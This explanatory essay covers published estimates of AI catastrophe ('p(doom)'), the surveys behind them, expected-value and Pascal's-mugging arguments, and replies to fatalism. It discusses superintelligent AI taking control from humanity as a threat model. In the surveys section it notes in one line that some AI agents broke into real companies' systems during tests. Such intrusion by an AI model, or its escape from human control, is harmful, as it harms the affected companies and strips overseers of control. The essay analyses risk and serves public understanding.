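# How the case for action changes when estimates of AI catastrophe are high

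## Who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% to 90%, and what do the numbers mean?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI kills all humans or permanently takes control of the future from them. Researchers who fear one are usually thinking of superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. Its developers might therefore be unable to correct it or switch it off. Nobody has built superintelligence, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to. Some of their senior staff and several of the scientists who founded the field think the attempt has a substantial chance of ending in catastrophe.

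P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe. The term started around 2009 as shorthand on an internet forum, partly as a dark joke. It reached the newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and prominent scientists began to warn about what might follow. Published estimates range from zero to above 99%.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote about a scenario in which transformative AI arrives soon, and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. A year later an interviewer told Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on superintelligence, that the interviewer's own guess was "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent". Leike answered, "That's probably the range I would give too." The exchange appears in *AI Experts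 on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject.

Someone who gives a range that wide is mostly declining to be confident in either direction, and may still be fairly optimistic. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike put an 85% chance on some version of OpenAI's plan succeeding at aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. His estimate had been about 60% the year before. The remaining 15% chance of failure is already near the bottom of the 10% to 90% range, and a catastrophe could happen even if the plan produced a working method, because a careless developer could ignore it.

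Some arguments are easier to follow in odds than in percentages. The odds of survival are the probability of survival divided by the probability of catastrophe. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, they are 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9 to 1. They are 1 to 1 at 50% and 1 to 9 at 90%.

### Why two estimates are hard to compare

People who collect p(doom) figures tend to attach warnings to them. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart from Simon Fraser University, notes that conditions, time horizons and definitions of "doom" vary. The campaign group PauseAI, which keeps its own list, says people often leave out the time horizon.

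A forecaster's figure can double depending on which event it covers. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, gave separate probabilities for different bad outcomes. He put 20% on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and 46% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in the same period. The 46% was the sum of 22% for an AI takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover (in a more destructive kind of war, for instance) and 15% for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. Takeover is a catastrophe in the sense defined above, but extinction in a war counts only if AI brought the war about, so Christiano's comparable figure is between 22% and 31%. Fortune (2023) quoted a higher number from an interview with him that spring, "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly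 after AI reaches human level.

David Krueger, a computer scientist who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, also distinguishes extinction from disempowerment. He told Henri Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that the end of humanity was "more likely than not" on the current trajectory. He described disempowerment as an outcome in which people survive at the edge of a society that AI runs, perhaps in much smaller numbers, and live as pets or farm animals do now.

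Estimates depend on the period they cover because risk accumulates. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, how likely AI was to cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity, a milder event than extinction. Their median answer was 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100. Quoting only the 2100 figure would make them look twenty-four times as worried as quoting only the 2030 figure. Christiano's ten-year period has no fixed calendar dates because it begins only when powerful AI exists.

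The same beliefs can also produce different estimates, depending on whether the question assumes that superintelligence gets built. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2040, a 60% chance of an AI catastrophe by then if someone does, and no chance of one otherwise. The researcher would say 60% if a journalist asked how dangerous superintelligence would be, but 30% (0.5 × 0.6) if the journalist asked for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040.

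The same arithmetic can make real people seem to disagree more than they do. Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, gave about 20% in 2023. He based that figure on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a somewhat better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI safety institute, gave 50% if someone creates superintelligence. Irving's number is more than twice Bengio's, but their estimates of the danger once the technology exists are nearly the same.

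Some people give conditional forecasts without numbers. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if developers build it before alignment is more robust, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. This forecast doesn't include how likely he thinks developers are to build it that early.

Estimates also depend on how much effort people make to prevent catastrophe. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander estimates the chance that the first AIs humanity could no longer stop would want to eliminate humanity. He puts it at 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as normal corporate incentives encourage, and at 20% given the effort they actually make. If humanity avoids that outcome, he sees a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential,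 including dictatorship by humans. If the 30% applies to the remaining 80% of cases, the total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. Someone could therefore honestly report Alexander's p(doom) as 20%, 44% or 50%.

Baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody takes the action under discussion, so it depends on the action. For all the safety work that companies do beyond what commerce would make them do, Alexander's baseline is 50%. For one more researcher joining the existing effort, it is close to 20%, because everyone else's work goes ahead regardless. Christiano's estimates differ in a similar way. He put the chance of takeover by human-built AI at 15%, allowing for the efforts people will realistically make, and at around 50% with no effort at all, though he doubted that "no effort" is a fully coherent assumption.

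### Individual estimates

The table gives estimates from people who build AI systems, study them or work on their safety. An empty cell in the fourth column means that the person gave a number without a date or condition.

| Who | Figure | Event | Horizon or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | | If Anyone Builds It |
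| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | up to 20% | AI destroys humanity | | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic, 2026 | more than 10% | human extinction | within a decade | Axios |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, 2024 | 50% | AI wipes out humanity | "undefined time period" | If Anyone Builds It |
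| David Krueger | more than 50% | human extinction | on the current trajectory | Mattila |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, 2023 | 70% | "AI doom" | | If Anyone Builds It |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, 2023 | more than 80% | "doom" | | If Anyone Builds It |

Hinton appears twice because he has given two kinds of estimate. His own impression of the danger is more than 50%, but his estimate falls to 10–20% once he allows for the views of others. This kind of adjustment can be large. Someone whose own estimate is 50%, and who gives equal weight to forecasters at 1%, ends up near 25%. Amodei's 25% is the hardest to classify, since things could go really, really badly without anyone losing control of the future.

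Estimates also change. Hendrycks's rose from about 20% to more than 80% in two years. Kokotajlo thinks people with estimates below roughly 20% are "being very unreasonable".

Yudkowsky's estimate is above the 10% to 90% range, at more than 95%, and he and Soares want governments to ban the development of superintelligence. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk below 0.01%. He argues that a superintelligent machine would have no intrinsic drive to preserve itself. The investor Marc Andreessen puts the risk at zero. Others take the danger seriously but think it improbable. The philosopher William MacAskill has given 1–10%, the statistician Nate Silver 5–10%, and Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, up to 10%.

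### Surveys

Famous people who publicly estimate the chance of AI catastrophe are a poor sample. People who find the idea absurd have little reason to publish a number, while those alarmed by it often go into safety research, where interviewers ask for one. Surveys correct for some of this bias.

In 2022 the research group AI Impacts polled 738 researchers from two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*. The median was 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, and 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. In a 2023 poll of 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers, the median estimate for extinction or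 similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years was again 5%. The mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high answers.

On this evidence, the typical AI researcher put the chance below 10%, but a very large minority put it at 10% or higher. Both polls predate the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, some of which broke into real companies' systems during tests.

The superforecasters' answers from 2026 are much newer and much lower. They have risen since earlier rounds of the same survey but remain far below the figures that AI specialists and the general public give. How much weight they deserve is open to dispute. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years and resemble past events, and questions about AI catastrophe do neither. They have also underestimated AI before. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at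 the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Misjudging how fast AI improves is a different error from misjudging how dangerous it is, but the first can lead to the second, because a forecaster who expects slow progress will expect little danger from AI by 2050.

### The Coxon episode

Until recently, few people outside a small professional circle paid attention to these numbers. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that staff at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would behave as responsibly. *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon told Axios he had left before any of his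 equity vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

There had been resignations of this kind before, and the writer Cal Newport found the replies more shocking. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who also leads a team there, posted in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

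Coxon's post drew more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026). When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million (Lichtenberg, 2026). Politicians from both American parties responded to Coxon's post almost at once. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development.

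None of this made the estimates more credible. Hubinger's number was no higher than the one Hinton had been giving since 2023, and it was close to the 2022 survey median for losing control. Lichtenberg attributes much of the reach to timing, because Americans had already turned against data centers that year. He also points to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether this warning was true. The replies are some evidence, though, because Hubinger and Marks know the state of alignment research at their own company and had commercial reasons to keep quiet. Forlini instead complained that Coxon had not told people what they were supposed to do.

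### Judgments, not frequencies

Unlike an insurer's estimate of fire risk, a p(doom) is not based on a measured frequency, because there is no record of how many civilizations survived building superintelligence. People reach their figures by weighing arguments about how AI systems behave, how hard alignment is and what companies and governments will do, and careful people weigh these differently. The outcome will not show which estimate was right, because humanity's survival would be consistent with a risk of either 10% or 90%.

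Many of those who give numbers admit that their estimates are rough. Christiano asked readers to treat his as having "0.5 significant figures" and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, offered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" in 2011 and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. AI Impacts, which collects such statements, describes them as glimpses of a person's thinking at one moment. It therefore makes sense to ignore the difference between 20% and 25%, but the gap between LeCun's estimate and Yudkowsky's is too large to attribute to rounding.

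Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a single number doesn't show why someone's p(doom) is high. One person may believe the world mostly cannot prevent catastrophe, while another believes it can but won't. Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, avoids this problem by explaining that his other 60% consists largely of "we can pause". Yudkowsky and Soares would rather see a separate probability for each response society might choose. They worry that if most pessimists expect inaction, but everyone else hears them saying that action is useless, the numbers could help bring about a preventable disaster.

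## If the risk is that high, is an expected-value argument still needed?

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one in a million chance of winning $2 million has an expected value of $2, so by this measure it is worth buying for $1. Some philosophers have argued for preventing human extinction in the same way, multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value, and critics have distrusted the result. People who put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% or more often reply that they don't need that argument. They don't if they only want to show that the problem matters, but to decide what to do about it they still have to calculate expected values, using a different probability from p(doom).

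### The argument from astronomical stakes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known version of the expected-value argument, which Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes and criticizes. Bostrom considered how many people could live in the future if humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's potential, whether or not AI causes it. His conservative estimate left out space colonization and minds that run on computers, but he still put the expected loss at more than 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), a change too small for anyone to detect, is then worth at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

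Critics compare the expected-value argument to the wager of the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an eternity in heaven outweighs the finite sacrifices of being a Christian. Yudkowsky coined the name "Pascal's mugging" for a version with finite stakes. A stranger demands money and promises or threatens something so vast that paying has the higher expected value, however little the victim believes the stranger. The reference entry *Pascal's mugging* describes one response, which is to assume that the chance of anyone being able to affect 10ⁿ people is only about 1 in 10ⁿ, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

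There are also practical reasons to distrust expected-value arguments that rest on tiny probabilities. Ozy Brennan points out in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* that people can reason tolerably well about a chance of 1 in 10,000 but not about 1 in a sextillion. At that scale, many bizarre possibilities are about as likely as the one under discussion, including some in which the same action does harm. Brennan adds that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value tend to pick one they have overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. The error is likely to be larger for more speculative options.

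### A danger to people now alive

None of this applies to a 10% risk within the lifetimes of people who already exist. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 10% risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths, around ten times the toll of the Second World War. If the catastrophe had an even chance of disempowering people instead of killing them, the figure would be 400 million. A reader can find either number alarming without counting future generations or taking a view on space colonization.

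Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within a decade. They gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None gave a tiny probability and then appealed to the septillions of people who might one day live. Brennan's own estimate is much lower, perhaps 1%, but that is still an ordinary probability, about the share of Americans in prison or jail. Engineers who work on sodium-ion batteries or malaria vaccines would put the chance that their product kills everyone below 1%.

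In the late 1930s, Leo Szilard was trying to persuade Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously, and Fermi called them a remote possibility. Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that this was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". Yudkowsky (2013) retells the story in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, but he rejects the practice of multiplying small probabilities by large stakes and doesn't treat the story as a vindication of it. He thinks Fermi had no good physical reason to go as low as ten percent, and suspects Fermi would have said one percent if he had foreseen Rabi's answer.

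A government can reach a similar conclusion with the method it already uses to assess road safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of US measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, including better detection of new pathogens and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, so their figures cover causes other than AI and leave out a loss of control over AI that most people survive.

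The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such an event is at least 5 in 9. Across 330 million Americans, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points therefore saves about 181,500 lives in expectation. American agencies assign a dollar value to saving one life through small reductions in many people's risk, called the value of a statistical life. At $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that all the benefits arrive at the end of the decade and discount them at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Americans who are already alive receive about 80% of that, or $517 billion, so the benefits to them alone exceed the package's cost. On assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of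 3%), the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The economist Charles Jones reached a compatible result for AI alone. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he finds that if the risk is about 1%, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce it is justified in most of the scenarios he models, even when he places no value on future generations.

Shulman and Thornley see a political advantage in leaving future generations out of the argument. A government that took astronomical stakes seriously would have to impose extreme costs on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley also think such a government would gain little extra safety, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit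 test and later measures have less risk left to remove. Suppose a pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping and a 10% chance of ending civilization if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

A reader of Brennan's essay objected that critics who mention Pascal usually accept that extinction is possible, and that the small probability they have in mind is that of a future with septillions of people. A high risk of extinction makes such a future even less likely, so this criticism grows stronger as p(doom) rises. How much stronger depends on whether the risk is temporary. If humanity faced a 10% risk once and was safe afterwards, its long future would be only a tenth less likely. If it faced a 10% risk every decade, it would have a 35% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in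 38,000 chance of lasting a millennium. For someone who believes the risk will stay high, the argument from astronomical stakes is therefore weak, but the danger to people now alive is still a strong argument for action.

The most fragile number in Shulman and Thornley's calculation is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To defend it, they imagine a huge set of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, and the result depends directly on it. The calculation doesn't use the baseline risk, which they put at about 1.85% for the decade. If they had put it at 20%, the benefit would still be $646 billion, provided the package still reduced the risk by 0.1 points.

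### The coin at the end of time

Thornley later wrote a short post about the same distinction, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). Thornley argues that some people are wrong to dismiss AI safety work as a Pascal's mugging, and that others are wrong to reply that it cannot be one because p(doom) is high. The post includes a story to show what is wrong with the reply.

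In Thornley's thought experiment, God will flip a coin at the end of time. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. Everybody knows this, so the baseline risk of hell is 50%. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is a 1 in a bajillion chance that the stranger is telling the truth (a bajillion is Thornley's joke term for an astronomically large number). The stranger points out that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. The passer-by protests that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger replies that it can't be, because the outcome he is offering to prevent has a probability of 50%.

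The stranger's reply is true, but it gives the passer-by no reason to pay. Let *q* be the probability that the stranger can do what he promises. If the passer-by keeps the wallet, the chance of hell is 50%. If the passer-by pays, it is 50% × (1 − *q*), because the chance is still 50% if the stranger is lying. Paying therefore lowers the chance of hell by *q*/2, or 1 in 2 bajillion. With 10 bajillion people at stake, that saves five people in expectation, which seems well worth one wallet. Most people still think paying would be foolish, and the offer is a mugging because the arithmetic conflicts with that common-sense judgment.

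*q*/2 is the difference-making probability, the probability that a given action turns catastrophe into survival. It can't exceed the baseline risk, since nobody can prevent a catastrophe that was not going to happen, but it can be arbitrarily small however high that risk is. If the coin were certain to land tails, paying would make a difference with probability *q* instead of *q*/2, and the offer would be just as bad. The example doesn't depend on theology either, since the stranger could equally promise to divert an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting the Earth.

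### Replies to Thornley

Thornley doesn't think that AI safety work is a mugging. He thinks the outcome is still unsettled and that nearly all his readers are within about four personal connections of a president or the head of an AI company, so their chances of making a difference are far better than 1 in a bajillion. Those chances could still be small, because the connections can be weak. If each of four people in a chain has a 10% chance of persuading the next, the message gets through with a probability of 1 in 10,000. At 1% each, the probability is 1 in 100 million. The person at the end of the chain would also have to do something that works.

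Other readers asked whether voting and cancer research are Pascal's muggings too. Voting is the better comparison for someone whose chance of making a difference is small. Gregory Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* cites an estimate that one vote among *n* has a probability between 1/*n* and 10/*n* of deciding an election. With 100 million voters, the chance is at most 1 in 10 million. Voting can still be worthwhile because the number of people who benefit from a better government grows roughly as fast as the chance of deciding the election shrinks. Lewis also describes airline pilots, who rehearse engine failures that most of them will never experience. He proposes that nobody should call a probability of one in a million or more Pascalian. He suspects the threshold should be even lower, because any sensible habit can be divided into single acts that each make a negligible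 difference. By his rough figures, crossing a road once without looking both ways adds about an 8 in a million chance of injury.

One reader pointed out that cancer researchers achieve useful partial results every year and can see when a treatment works, whereas people in AI safety find it harder to make a difference and harder to know whether they have. This matters because confidence in a small probability depends on the evidence behind it. The mathematics of elections and the observed orbits of asteroids can support very small numbers, but estimates of what one person contributes to AI safety rest on much thinner evidence. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates what one more career adds when 350 people already work in the field, using a model its author calls extremely naive. The model assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and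 it gives a probability of 49 in a million that the additional career makes the difference.

Whether 49 in a million is Pascalian depends on whose threshold one uses. It is above Lewis's one in a million but below the 1 in 10,000 in *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, which warns against dismissing anything more probable than that. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* points out that few people have tried to defend a particular threshold on principle. Some people accept a probability of this size and would give it a smaller share of their time, but not a career. Yudkowsky avoids the problem by applying his ban on tiny probabilities to whole projects. If a line of work has a serious chance of succeeding, he does not consider it Pascalian to give one more dollar, even though the dollar adds little to that chance.

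A more troubling reply came from a reader who noted that the stranger in the alley can only help or do nothing, whereas someone who works on AI safety might make a catastrophe more likely. The reader added that most people in the field believe some respected safety efforts are harmful but disagree about which ones. Thornley accepted the point. *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker who suggests that early warnings about AI may have contributed to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and so accelerated the technology. The speaker was unsure whether this was true and, if so, whether it was clearly bad. Because such harm is possible, the useful quantity is the chance of preventing a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one.

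One reader complained that Thornley was attacking a straw man, since everyone he knew who declined to donate to AI safety already thought the chance of influencing the outcome was too low. Another defended people who cite a high p(doom), saying that they are usually debating what society or the American government should do and assume that a government could substantially lower a high risk if it tried. Thornley agreed that this assumption is safe enough to leave unstated for a government, but called it far too doubtful for an individual.

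### Three deciders at 50% baseline risk

Suppose three decision-makers accept that the risk of catastrophe is 50% and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. The table's probabilities that each one's action would make the difference are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

| Who decides | Action | Assumed difference-making probability | Risk afterwards | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
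| One researcher | a career in alignment research | 1 in 100,000 | 49.999% | 80,000 |
| A foundation | $1 billion in grants | 1 in 1,000 | 49.9% | 8 million |
| A large government | a $500 billion program of research and regulation | 1 in 20 | 45% | 400 million |

The government has the easiest decision. If it counts only its own 330 million citizens and values each life at $7 million, the program's benefits exceed its cost, before discounting, as long as the probability that it averts a catastrophe is above about 1 in 4,600. That would still hold if the assumed probability were two hundred times too high. Officials can therefore reasonably conclude from "the risk is 50%" that "we should spend heavily", although they would still need to find out whether a cheaper program would do as well.

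The foundation could also spend its money on other causes. According to a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, anyone who can lower existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion saves lives more cheaply than the top charities of GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness. On the assumed figures, the foundation pays $10 billion per percentage point, so it should fund AI safety. But the comment also suggests that further donations probably achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion spent on the problem. If the foundation's grants were 10 times less effective than assumed, it would pay $100 billion per point and still do better than GiveWell's charities. If they were 100 times less effective, it would pay $1 trillion per point. A foundation that cared only about people now alive should then buy malaria nets instead,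 even though the baseline risk is still 50%.

The researcher's expected-value calculation clearly favors alignment research, but the result is hard to trust. GiveWell's benchmark works out at roughly $3,000 per life, so a researcher who took a better-paid job and donated $1.5 million over a career would save about 500 people. Alignment research would save as many in expectation if it had only a 1 in 16 million chance of making the difference, which is far below any of the thresholds above. At the assumed chance of 1 in 100,000, it would save 160 times as many. But side effects could cancel this advantage. If the same career also had a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps by speeding up AI development, the net gain would fall from 80,000 expected lives to 8,000. If that chance were 1.1 in 100,000, there would be a net loss of 8,000 expected lives. Nobody can estimate these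 chances precisely enough to tell the two cases apart, so the researcher has better reason to look for projects that are unlikely to backfire than to refine the calculation.

### What a high estimate settles

A high p(doom), if correct, is enough to establish that the danger deserves serious attention. *The basic argument for AI safety* reaches that conclusion from a much lower figure, arguing that if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that humanity might not survive, society should investigate urgently and invest in precautions. This argument uses no astronomical numbers and hardly any multiplication. Brennan goes further and wants to make it illegal to deploy an advanced AI that nobody has verified to be aligned. Many people would accept such a rule on the ordinary moral ground that companies may not expose everyone else to a substantial risk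 of death, whatever the expected benefits.

One reader of *The basic argument for AI safety* replied that AI risk is no longer neglected, because companies, universities and some governments already spend large sums on it. If so, the next dollar may achieve less than the first ones did, though the danger is just as important. We can't tell how much less from a p(doom) of 10%, 50% or 90%. A donor choosing between a laboratory's alignment team and a campaign for regulation has to estimate what each would change, what it would cost and how it might backfire. Both address the same catastrophe, so its baseline probability is no reason to prefer either.

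## If catastrophe is likely, is trying to prevent it futile?

Someone who hears that the risk of AI catastrophe is 90% may conclude that trying to prevent it is pointless. People give at least five reasons for this: the outcome is already settled, nothing known would work, one person cannot make a difference, someone else will build the technology anyway, or it is too late. All five imply that acting would change little, but a high estimate of the risk is weaker evidence for that than it seems.

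### The outcome is settled

Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero's *de Fato*, written in 44 BC, applies it to a sick man. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor, and if he is fated not to, he won't recover either way. One or the other is fated, so calling a doctor is pointless. Cicero adds that the argument can equally be made without fate, by assuming that the statement "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

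The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument that it makes action futile. He held that some outcomes will happen whatever anyone does, while others are fated only together with the actions that cause them. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will do so whether or not he sleeps with his wife. Similarly, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains that it can be true both that he will recover and that he would have died without treatment. Carneades, a later skeptic, disliked this reply because he thought that if earlier causes fixed everything, including the decision to call the doctor, nothing would be in our power. But he took it as obvious that some things are in our power, so he too had no reason to think that calling the doctor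 was futile.

To make prevention pointless, catastrophe would have to be equally likely whether or not people acted. A forecast is an average over both possibilities:

*p* = *a* × *c*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *c*₀

A forecaster's overall probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), depends on how likely people are to take a particular action and how likely catastrophe is with and without it. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that governments will impose a halt, meaning an enforced stop to the development of more capable AI. The forecaster expects catastrophe with 50% probability if they do and with certainty if they don't, so the overall probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1, or 90%. A second forecaster might think the risk is 90% whatever governments do. Both would report the same p(doom), but only the first believes a halt would reduce the risk, cutting it in half.

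The formula also shows that a high estimate limits how much some actions could help. If a forecaster is 90% sure that people will take an action, and still puts the risk at 90%, then *c*₁ must be at least about 89%. So a very pessimistic forecaster can't expect much safety from work that companies are almost certain to do, because the forecast already accounts for it. That work may still be worth doing, since the risk could be 100% without it. An unlikely measure could reduce the risk much more without contradicting the forecast.

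Some outcomes are inevitable. Everyone now alive will eventually die, whatever doctors do. But to show that AI catastrophe is like mortality rather than a treatable illness, a fatalist needs evidence about what would cause the catastrophe and what people could do to interrupt those causes.

### Nothing known works

Many pessimists give high estimates because alignment research has not produced a reliable method, so a high estimate is at least relevant to whether prevention is futile. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is evidence that no such method exists yet. But the lack of a method makes effort futile only if nobody will find one in time and there is no other way to lower the risk.

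The history of penicillin is a case where the lack of a known remedy was a reason to work harder. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, notes that Alexander Fleming saw the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year in 1930. Doctors could truthfully have told many of those patients that no known drug would save them, even though a usable lead had already been published. But researchers have also spent decades on diseases that they still can't cure, and alignment could turn out to be just as hard to solve.

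Grace is more interested in the other ways to lower the risk. In a satirical dialogue, she describes people who spend a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, find it too hard and give up. When someone suggests stopping others from building a dangerous one, they answer that coordinating so many people would be unrealistic. Grace thinks they hold the two projects to different standards. She argues that if Yudkowsky had reacted to the obstacles in alignment in 2005 as her friends react to the obstacles in slowing AI down, he would have given up and the field of AI safety would not exist.

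If the objection is right about alignment, it should still change how people spend money. It makes sense to pay for a search for methods, or for time to search, but not for the large-scale use of a method that nobody has reason to trust.

### One person cannot make a difference

One person's career is unlikely to make the difference whether the risk is 1% or 90%, but that doesn't mean the joint effort is futile. If 10,000 people together have a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe, each contributes on average a 1 in 100,000 chance. If they all decided not to take part because their own contribution was so small, the whole 10% chance would be lost.

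Grace blames some of the discouragement on careless use of the word "we". People ask what AI safety researchers or the United States could do, find no good option, and conclude that nobody has one. But if the only thing stopping the United States from slowing down is fear that China would race ahead, then China is in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown, and someone could try to tell the Chinese so. Grace also guesses that convincing the ten most important leaders of AI labs would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for this.

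The objection still has force for a person with no relevant skills, contacts or money, who may do more good in another field.

### Someone else will build it anyway

Coxon attributed this reasoning to Anthropic's staff. It assumes that if one developer stops, another will build something at least as dangerous at about the same time. Many high estimates rest partly on that assumption, since a forecaster who expects an uncontrolled race will expect it to end badly. But Grace uses a simple game to show that the danger also weakens the incentive to race.

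Two players have ten units of wealth each, and either can pay one unit to build a weapon. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. This is an ordinary arms race, in which building is the better choice whatever the rival does. The risk of catastrophe can be added as a probability *d* that building by either player destroys the wealth of both. Grace calculates the payoffs when *d* is 50% and 100%, and the same calculation can be extended to every value of *d*. A player who builds alone gains 9 − 20*d* on average, compared with 0 if both hold back. If the rival builds, building too yields −1 − 10*d* on average, compared with −10 for holding back.

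| Chance that building destroys everyone | Better choice if the rival holds back | Better choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| below 45% | build | build |
| 45% to 90% | hold back | build |
| above 90% | hold back | hold back |

The thresholds are artificial, because Grace made up the payoffs and human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of a research program. Still, the more likely a technology is to kill its builder, the less anyone gains by building it first. At intermediate levels of risk, each player wants to do what the other does, so both would benefit from keeping an agreement to hold back.

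However, the players act on their own estimates, which may be wrong. A company whose leaders believe the risk is 5% will keep building even if the true figure is 95%. High risk therefore leads to restraint only when the people in charge believe the risk is high.

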